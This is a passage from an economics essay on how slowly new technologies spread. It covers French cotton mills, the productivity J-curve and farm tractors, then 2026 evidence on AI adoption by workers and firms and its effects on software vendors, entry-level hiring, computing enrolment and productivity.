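Factories changed both their machines and their layouts during electrification, which makes it hard to separate the benefits of each. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) studies French cotton spinning, where the two are easier to separate. Before mechanisation, workers spun cotton at home. The new machines needed water power and close supervision, so owners had to build factories, and nobody yet knew how to design or run a cotton mill.

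Officials surveyed 340 mechanised cotton-spinning mills in 1806 and 528 in about 1840. Researchers compared these mills with iron and paper making, which had taken place in plants for centuries. All three industries adopted new techniques in these years, but only cotton spinning had to invent a new way of organising work.

In 1806, a mill at the 90th percentile of productivity sold 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th percentile. By 1840 the ratio was 3.2. Average productivity grew about 2.3-fold, which the paper reports as 82% because it measures growth in logarithms. Nearly all of the narrowing came from gains among the least productive mills. The paper's annual rates imply that output per worker grew 3.8-fold at the 10th percentile and 1.4-fold at the 90th. In paper milling, productivity rose by similar proportions across the whole range, and in ironworking the best plants gained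 slightly more than the rest.

The mill buildings help explain why. Early owners chose the number and shape of the floors almost at random, and later mills converged on similar designs. An owner also had to carry power to every floor, keep vibration from shaking the walls apart, reduce the risk of fire and get workers to keep pace with a continuous line. A serious mistake in any of these could spoil the rest, as in Kremer's O-ring theory.

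Few owners overcame a bad mill design through experience. Less productive mills closed and better ones opened, often near successful mills whose methods they could copy. Newer mills were more productive even after Juhász and colleagues adjusted for the age of their machines, which suggests that knowing how to lay out a mill mattered more than years of experience running one. The researchers have data for only two points in time, and they had to estimate sales in 1806 from quantities and official prices. But the result holds up under many checks, including adjustments for region and wartime disruption.

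This industry absorbed the technology mostly as new firms replaced old ones over about 35 years. That can help yarn buyers but badly hurt the people who own or work in the first mills.

### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) use this kind of history to develop a theory of why productivity figures can mislead. A major technology needs other investments before firms benefit from it, such as training and new processes, products and business models. Official statistics mostly miss these investments because the accounts don't record a better procedure as something the firm has made, as they would a lathe.

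Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the work instead. Then the ten return to production, and the 100 workers together make 15% more than they did before the redesign began.

| Period | Goods made in a year | Output per worker in official figures | Output per worker if the redesign counts as output |
|---|---|---|---|
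| Before | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two years of reorganising | 90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Afterwards | 115 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

The official figures fall by 10% and then jump by 28% (1.15 ÷ 0.90), although the firm never becomes less productive and its real improvement is 15%. Even that 15% is partly a return on the two years of redesign. On a graph, the official figures form a J shape.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to American data on computer hardware and software and estimated that true productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017. In 2018 they judged that investments related to AI had a small but growing effect.

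An initial dip in productivity is weak evidence that a rise will follow, because a useless tool also lowers productivity at first. The last column of the electrification table, for instance, has roughly the shape the theory predicts, but output per unit of capital had been falling since 1879, before any factory had an electric motor. Better evidence would be that firms are spending time on new procedures and training, and that those firms later pull ahead of similar ones that are not.

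### Tractors and sensible waiting

Some delays can be explained without reorganisation. American farmers took half a century to replace horses with tractors. They had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about three million in 1960. After inflation, tractors cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, but farmers bought far more in the later decades. Many historians concluded that farmers in the 1920s had been too slow to adopt them, perhaps because they lacked credit or their farms were too small.

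Manuelli and Seshadri tested this with a model that leaves out all such obstacles. Its farmers can rent any machine or animal by the year, need no time to learn, and always choose the cheapest combination of tractors, horses and labour. The researchers used actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, and a quality index based on the features of nearly every tractor model sold. The simulated farmers bought tractors at close to the real pace.

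Improvements in tractors and changes in farm wages explain most of the delay. The quality of the average tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, so the price of a given amount of work fell even though the price of a tractor did not. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses need more human labour than tractors, so they remained a reasonable choice until labour became expensive. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model predicted about 30% too few tractors by the late 1950s. With quality held constant instead, the shortfall was much larger.

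Buying a machine early also costs more if a better one is expected soon. Apart from fuel and repairs, owning a machine for a year costs its price today minus the discounted value of what it will sell for next year. Suppose a tractor costs $1,000 and the interest rate is 5%. If ordinary wear reduces its resale value to $950, a year's use costs $1,000 − $950/1.05 ≈ $95. If a better model comes out and the resale value falls to $800, the year costs about $238. A farmer who expects a better model therefore has a good reason to keep using horses until it arrives.

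The close fit is less impressive than it looks. Manuelli and Seshadri estimated how easily tractors replace horses from the same years the model then explains, and they adjusted general farm productivity so that total output matched the record. They also used five-year average prices, which they admit partly stand in for the cost of adjusting. They take improvements in tractors as given, so the model leaves out obstacles that slowed the manufacturers.

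Gross, in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, supports the idea that quality affected adoption. Early tractors were useful for only some crops and tasks, where they spread quickly. Other farmers waited until manufacturers had made tractors general enough to do their work.

It also makes sense that reorganising mattered less on farms than in cotton mills. A tractor pulled much the same equipment across the same fields as the horses had, while cotton mills replaced spinning wheels in people's homes.

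### What this implies for a cheap tool that keeps improving

The waiting theory gives little reason to put off trying a coding agent. An agent costs much less than a tractor or a cotton mill and runs on a computer the user already owns. It improves every few months, but a subscriber usually gets the next model automatically and can cancel if it disappoints, whereas a farmer who bought a tractor in 1925 had to buy another to get a better one. Under the theory, people should start using an agent as soon as it does their own kind of work well enough to be worth the money. They should start later where wages are low, because the labour it saves is worth less there.

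The reorganisation theory also allows for quick adoption, since neither buildings nor machines delay it. The two theories differ mainly on what happens after adoption.

| | If delay is mostly sensible waiting | If delay is mostly the cost of reorganising |
|---|---|---|
| When gains appear | Soon after adoption, since people adopt when it pays | Well after adoption, perhaps following a dip |
| Differences between similar firms | Small | Large at first, then narrower |
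| Who gains most | Those with expensive labour and suitable tasks | New firms, or new projects, that people design around the tool |

The company that He and colleagues studied fits the last column better, because AI raised output far more in recent projects than in older ones, much as motors helped new factories more than old ones. But AI may also work better on newer code, as early tractors worked better for some crops.

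Even when a tool is free, firms still have to make other changes, such as retraining staff and deciding who checks the work, and these can take a long time. Juhász and colleagues cite an estimate that British mills needed two generations to learn how to manage factory workers well. Paying each spinner by the piece no longer made sense because the speed of the whole line determined how much anyone produced. Owners tried several other arrangements before settling on higher fixed wages around 1830. A firm whose programmers each direct several agents faces a similar problem, since the number of changes a person submits is no longer a good measure of their effort.

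Rapid improvement in AI tools may speed up adoption but slow reorganisation. In the J-curve example, the redesign costs 20 units of goods and brings in 15 a year, so it pays for itself after 16 months. If a new model makes the redesign obsolete after one year, the firm loses 5 units. Its managers may be right to buy the tool now and leave procedures alone until the tool changes less quickly. Changes that don't depend on a particular model are safer, such as automatic tests, clear rules about who may see which data, and written descriptions of what each program is for.

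A person who starts alone has an advantage over an established firm because they have no old procedures to replace. The first French mill owners, most of whom came from trade or banking rather than another industry, had the same advantage. But owners who opened mills later generally did better because they could copy designs that worked.

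## How fast are firms and workers adjusting to AI now?

Most people work for established organisations rather than for themselves. How quickly those organisations and their staff adjust to AI depends on several processes that run at very different speeds.

### Models, people and firms

AI models change fastest. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, models would become 81 times as efficient (3⁴) over the four years it takes to earn a typical bachelor's degree.

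Workers have also taken up the tools quickly. Gallup found that the share of American employees who use AI at work rose from 21% in mid-2023 to 50% in February 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). Only 13% used it daily. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming use a narrower measure, the share of people who used generative AI for work in the past week. That share rose from about 30% in late 2024 to nearly 40% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the writer Dror Poleg.

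Firms lag their employees in using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The share was just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. Older figures from the same survey, such as the roughly 9% of mid-2025, are not comparable because the Census Bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026).

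How far firms have reorganised around AI is harder to measure. In July 2026 Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to use AI and were getting large gains from it.

| | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of models | – | – | × 3 a year |
| Employees who use AI at work | 21%, mid-2023 | 50%, February 2026 | 11 points a year |
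| Workers who used it in the past week | About 30%, late 2024 | Nearly 40%, spring 2026 | 6 points a year |
| Firms that use AI | 18%, around December 2025 | 21%, spring 2026 | 7 points a year |
| Firms with large gains (Furman's judgement) | – | About 10%, July 2026 | Unknown |
| Training a graduate programmer | – | – | Four years |

The estimate of how fast firms are adopting AI is rough because it comes from two readings less than half a year apart. At seven percentage points a year, AI would take about 11 years to go from 10% to 90% of firms. That is slightly faster than most earlier innovations economists have measured.

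### Wide but shallow use

Half of employees use AI at work but only a fifth of firms do, partly because large firms are more likely to use it and employ more people. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with five workers each and 10 firms with 100 workers each. If 14 of the small firms and four of the large ones use AI, that is 18% of firms, but they employ 470 of the 1,450 workers, or 32%. The Census Bureau's working paper reports the same two percentages for the United States.

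Even 32% is less than the nearly 40% of workers who used AI in the past week. Some of the difference comes from schools and government offices, which the survey of firms leaves out. Some workers also probably use AI at firms whose managers report that the business doesn't. These workers can speed up their own tasks but can't change how the firm divides its work.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) measures AI use by occupation and task. In more than 80% of occupations, at least 20% of workers use AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's summary. The share reaches half in only 40% of occupations and for less than 3% of job tasks. So almost every occupation has some users, but AI use is routine for very few tasks.

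The time savings are modest too. In March 2026 the Census Bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. A quarter said less than one, and 31% said one to two, according to the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Suppose the average user saves two hours of a 40-hour week. If 40% of workers are users, AI saves

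0.4 × 2/40 = 2% of all working hours.

Furman told Yicai that AI might have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity since 2019. If both numbers were right, the economy's pass-through would be about a quarter. The other three-quarters could have gone into checking the AI's work, quality improvements that the statistics miss, or longer breaks.

Surveys by companies that sell AI give larger numbers. In *The Work AI Index 2026*, published by the workplace-AI vendor Glean, Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) report that workers believe AI saves them 11 hours a week. They still conclude that AI has reached the workplace but has not yet had much effect on organisations, which they attribute partly to "botsitting", the hidden work of looking after the tools.

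### How firms are reorganising

Furman divides firms into three groups. Most have not used AI on a significant scale, and about a tenth use it well. The rest have become less productive for now because they are paying people to work out what to do with AI and have not yet seen results. This is the early part of the J-curve. Furman did not publish data behind these groups, so they are an informed guess.

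Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. In late 2023 they expected the share using it to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to be using it by the following spring, and just over 21% were. This accuracy suggests that adoption now follows ordinary budgets and plans. Firms seem less able to predict what AI will do for them. According to TechInformed, the reasons early adopters gave for using it did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

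Larger firms are more likely to use AI in the United States, as Eurostat also found in Europe. In August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest US firms and more than a third of the largest used AI, according to Poleg's *Data Dashboard*. Small firms should find it easier to reorganise because they have fewer people to persuade, but large firms can assign a team to the work.

### Software companies and their customers

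In early 2026, investors worried that firms would adopt coding agents quickly enough to hurt software companies. Most business software is rented, usually for a monthly fee per user, and the agents made it seem possible that customers would build their own versions and cancel. Software companies' shares fell so sharply that people called the drop the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service" (SaaS), the industry's name for renting software.

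The shares then recovered. A fund of software shares rose 41% between April and mid-October (Ehsan, 2026, *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*). A 41% rise only reverses a 29% fall (1 ÷ 1.41 = 0.71), but Reuters reported on 6 October that the industry's shares were at their highest of the year. Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, attributed this to sharply higher earnings forecasts, which several analysts took to mean that the fears had been largely overstated. Sirois (2026), in *AI Isn't Eating SaaS*, credits strong summer results at Salesforce and ServiceNow, two of the largest sellers of business software.

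The shares fell again on 16 October. Moadel (2026), in *Enterprise Software Stocks Fall as AI Financing Worries Spread*, blames doubts about who would pay for the data centres. During the earlier fall, investors had feared that AI would work so well that it would hurt software companies.

Software vendors' good results in 2026 don't rule out a later loss of customers, because only some contracts expire each year. Suppose a vendor's contracts last three years and a third of them expire each year. If 15% of the customers whose contracts expire leave to build their own software, the vendor loses 5% of its revenue that year. A 5% price rise would offset nearly all of that loss. Software prices have risen, and Carollo and colleagues think new AI features may be part of the reason. Renewal rates would be a better guide than revenue, though they don't show whether a customer left to build a replacement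 or to buy from a rival.

Higher prices are still some evidence that few customers are leaving, because vendors would find it hard to charge more if building were an easy alternative.

A calculation shows why fewer firms may want to build their own software than investors feared. Suppose a vendor charges $600 a year per user. An in-house replacement takes 1,000 hours to build by hand or 200 hours with AI, at $75 an hour, and lasts three years. Someone also has to spend six hours a week fixing it, updating it and helping colleagues.

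| | Building, per year | Upkeep, per year | Total | Users needed for building to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | $25,000 | $23,400 | $48,400 | 81 |
| Built with AI | $5,000 | $23,400 | $28,400 | 48 |
| Built with AI, which also halves upkeep | $5,000 | $11,700 | $16,700 | 28 |

AI cuts the cost of building a tool to a fifth, but the number of users needed to make building worthwhile falls by less than half because upkeep costs the same as before. Vendors that charge high fees for simple tools with many users are most at risk. Vendors of payroll or customer-record software also provide security, legal compliance and connections to other systems, which a customer who leaves has to provide for itself.

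Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a firm building its own software. Its chief executive announced in 2024 that it was dropping Salesforce. He later explained that Klarna had moved its data into its own system, which still relied on other companies' software, and he doubted that most firms would do the same. Many employees build small internal tools, as security firms showed when they found such tools exposed online. But most of those tools probably replace a spreadsheet or nothing, so they cost software companies little revenue.

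### Entry-level jobs

Some of the clearest signs of adjustment are in hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many tasks a language model could help with and divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

Total employment in the sample rose 6% after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and rose 4% even in the group of jobs most exposed to AI. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). That shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

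The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, not because they dismissed more. It was largest in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, while employment was flat or growing where people mostly use AI to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience, and that new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge.

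Software developers were an early example. The first edition of the study, in August 2025, found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. The newest edition finds almost the same overall gap when it leaves out computer occupations, so a slump in technology hiring can't be the whole explanation. Job advertisements are a less reliable measure than payrolls, because AI has made them easier to write and may lead employers to post jobs they have little intention of filling.

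There are several reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole gap.

- Exposed jobs tend to need degrees. Once the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups halved, from 18 points to nine. In a second sample, it fell from 19 to six and was no longer statistically significant.
- Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed, it rose 13 points and then fell 30. Only the last 17 points took it below its earlier level.
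- The gap is much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about two points there, and possibly zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The payroll sample contains few firms with under ten employees, so it would miss young people who found work at very small firms.

Education is the hardest of these to settle. Controlling for it removes part of AI's own effect if AI replaces what universities teach, but the lower figure is right if graduates are struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. The later part of the decline is harder to explain without AI, because the decline continued for more than three years after the pandemic boom wore off.

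Other studies find little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in exposed occupations to official records and found no significant change in their pay or hours two years after ChatGPT came out. Their estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%. But they studied workers who already had jobs, so hiring could still have fallen, and their data predate the best agents. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes an American study that found a fall in early-career hiring. However, the fall began immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had used it, and some of the trend may have started earlier.

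Firms can stop hiring much faster than they can reorganise. Leaving a vacancy unfilled takes no training and saves the salary from the first month. So entry-level workers may lose job opportunities because of AI before most employers have learned to gain much from it. But if AI has raised productivity so little, employers have less reason to hire fewer juniors, which is another reason to be cautious about how much of the 19% to attribute to AI.

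### Students

Students have reacted too. In autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell 12.4% at four-year institutions, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% at graduate level, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total undergraduate enrolment rose 0.6%, and enrolment in health programmes at four-year institutions rose 6.2%. The figures are preliminary, but computing enrolment had already fallen the previous autumn, after a decade of rapid growth.

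These numbers include students in every year of study, so the change among new students is probably larger. If a four-year programme with 100 students in each year shrinks by 12.4%, it loses about 50 students. Unless older students left early, its new class is about half the size of the class that graduated.

Some students have moved to related subjects. Nearly 80,000 were studying data science or data analytics by autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education*. Part of the fall in computing enrolment may therefore be due to students taking similar courses under a different name.

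Students risk choosing a subject based on the current job market and graduating into a different one. Economists call this a *cobweb*, after the shape it makes on a graph of supply and demand. Suppose employers normally pay new computing graduates $80,000 and hire 80,000 of them a year. Each $1,000 rise in pay leads 800 more students to choose the subject, each $1,000 fall leads 800 fewer to choose it, and students graduate four years later. Pay rises by $1,000 for every 1,000 graduates employers are short. Suppose a slump cuts pay to $60,000 in 2026, and demand returns to normal by 2030.

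| Year | Graduates | Starting pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 80,000 | $60,000 |
| 2030 | 64,000 | $96,000 |
| 2034 | 92,800 | $67,200 |
| 2038 | 69,800 | $90,200 |

In the model, one bad year causes swings that are still large 12 years later, even with no further shocks. The real market has more ways to adjust. People from other fields can retrain, employers can recruit abroad, and some students look further ahead than this year's pay. But something similar happened after the dot-com crash. The number of computing bachelor's degrees awarded by American universities fell from about 59,000 in 2004 to about 38,000 in 2009, although employers had started hiring again long before then.

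The shift away from computer science will prove too large only if demand for junior programmers recovers. If AI agents permanently reduce that demand, the students who left made a good decision, and those who stayed may regret it. Nobody can forecast which is more likely for 2030, and forecasting is harder than it was in 2004 because AI may change the work twice during one degree. Universities can reduce the risk by teaching skills that are useful either way, such as specifying and testing programs, and by making it easy to switch subjects late.

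### Output per hour

If firms were reorganising successfully on a large scale, the economy would eventually produce more per hour of work. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which revised the first estimate of 2.1% on 8 December. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5% of the previous 12 years but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. In manufacturing, output per hour fell 0.1% over the year.

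Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, argues that so far AI has affected the economy mainly through demand. Spending on data centres was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. He estimates, using the Federal Reserve's economic model, that this spending raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the stock market boom that came with it. He thinks higher productivity has begun to add to supply as well, but describes the signs as "debatable and not large".

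High demand can itself make workers look more productive. A restaurant that fills its empty tables sells more per hour of work without any new technology. Investment has a similar effect. In simplified form,

growth in output per hour = growth in total factor productivity + ⅓ × growth in capital per hour.

*Total factor productivity* is the part of growth that more equipment can't explain, so better ways of working should raise it. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's version, which also removes the effect of working people and machines harder, grew only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew about 2.5%, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Carollo and colleagues also conclude that AI's effect has been small and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI.

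Some economists are more optimistic. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports Erik Brynjolfsson's view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms were starting to profit from earlier investments. Andrew McAfee, his frequent co-author, agreed in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, though he conceded that he should have qualified the claim with "probably".

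Brynjolfsson has bet the economist Robert Gordon that productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from early 2020 to the end of 2029. Brynjolfsson is likely to win, because growth has averaged about 2.3% a year for nearly seven years and now needs to average only about 0.8%. But much of that growth came before firms used generative AI, so a win would be weak evidence of AI's effect on productivity.

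A better test would be whether total factor productivity starts to grow faster in the industries that use AI most. Even then, the gain may be moderate. Furman expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, not to the 10% some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Workers may not receive much of the gain. In the year to the third quarter, average hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation, less than a third as fast as output per hour.

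### Whether organisations or AI will set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and getting those products adopted across the economy. They argue that adoption can't go faster than people, organisations and laws can change, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because users there need long experience with a new system before they can trust it. They therefore expect AI to take decades to spread, even if models improve every month.

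Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to become a "drop-in remote worker" that joins a firm and learns its systems as a new employee would, so the firm wouldn't need to redesign its work. He thought firms might gain little from weaker models, which would be awkward to fit in, and that the gains would come suddenly once the drop-in worker arrived.

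Slow adoption so far is therefore compatible with both views. They differ on what happens once models are good enough, and software is the place to look for evidence because agents are most capable there.

Several findings fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adjustment is slow. Little of the extra code turns into releases, and a company with no limit on its AI spending still needed months to double its pull requests. In the wider economy, Bick and colleagues found that use is shallow, and the effect on productivity is small. The speed of first use is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. Half of employees were using AI at work a little over three years after ChatGPT came out, whereas personal computers took an average of 14 years just to arrive in a country. They would probably answer that trying a chatbot is easier than changing a firm. The low figures for daily use support this,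 but if AI is the reason young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen so far in the same period, they need to explain that too.

The same company offers good evidence for the view that AI will do the work of adjusting. It relieved its shortage of reviewers by having AI do much of the reviewing. AI can also help firms move data out of old systems, document undocumented programs and train staff, which are some of the slowest parts of a reorganisation.

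But they have to explain why cheap and capable agents have not spread faster. One possible answer is that today's agents need too much supervision, and better ones won't. That may be true of technical work, but it is less convincing for changes that depend on agreement or responsibility. An agent can draft a hospital's new procedure, but the hospital has to decide who is responsible for mistakes, and its staff, insurers and regulators have to accept that decision.

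The two views imply different outcomes after a much better model comes out. If AI can do the adjusting, old firms and old projects should gain almost as quickly as new ones, and the share of tasks that most workers do with AI should jump from under 3% now. If organisations set the pace, new firms should keep pulling ahead and that share should rise by a few points a year. So far, the evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better for most of the economy and is more mixed for software.

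No group is changing as fast as the models, but some can use each new generation within months. These include experienced programmers, workers whose employers let them choose their own tools, and perhaps the tenth of firms that Furman had in mind. Judging by their sales, software vendors also seem to be keeping up. Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI, but they are not necessarily ahead in reorganising around it.

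Most small firms have yet to start adjusting to AI. People early in their careers are in the worst position, because they chose their training years ago and can't easily choose again. A computing student who enrolled in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, graduated in 2026 after employers had already cut back on hiring juniors, and has less of the experience that now seems to protect older workers.
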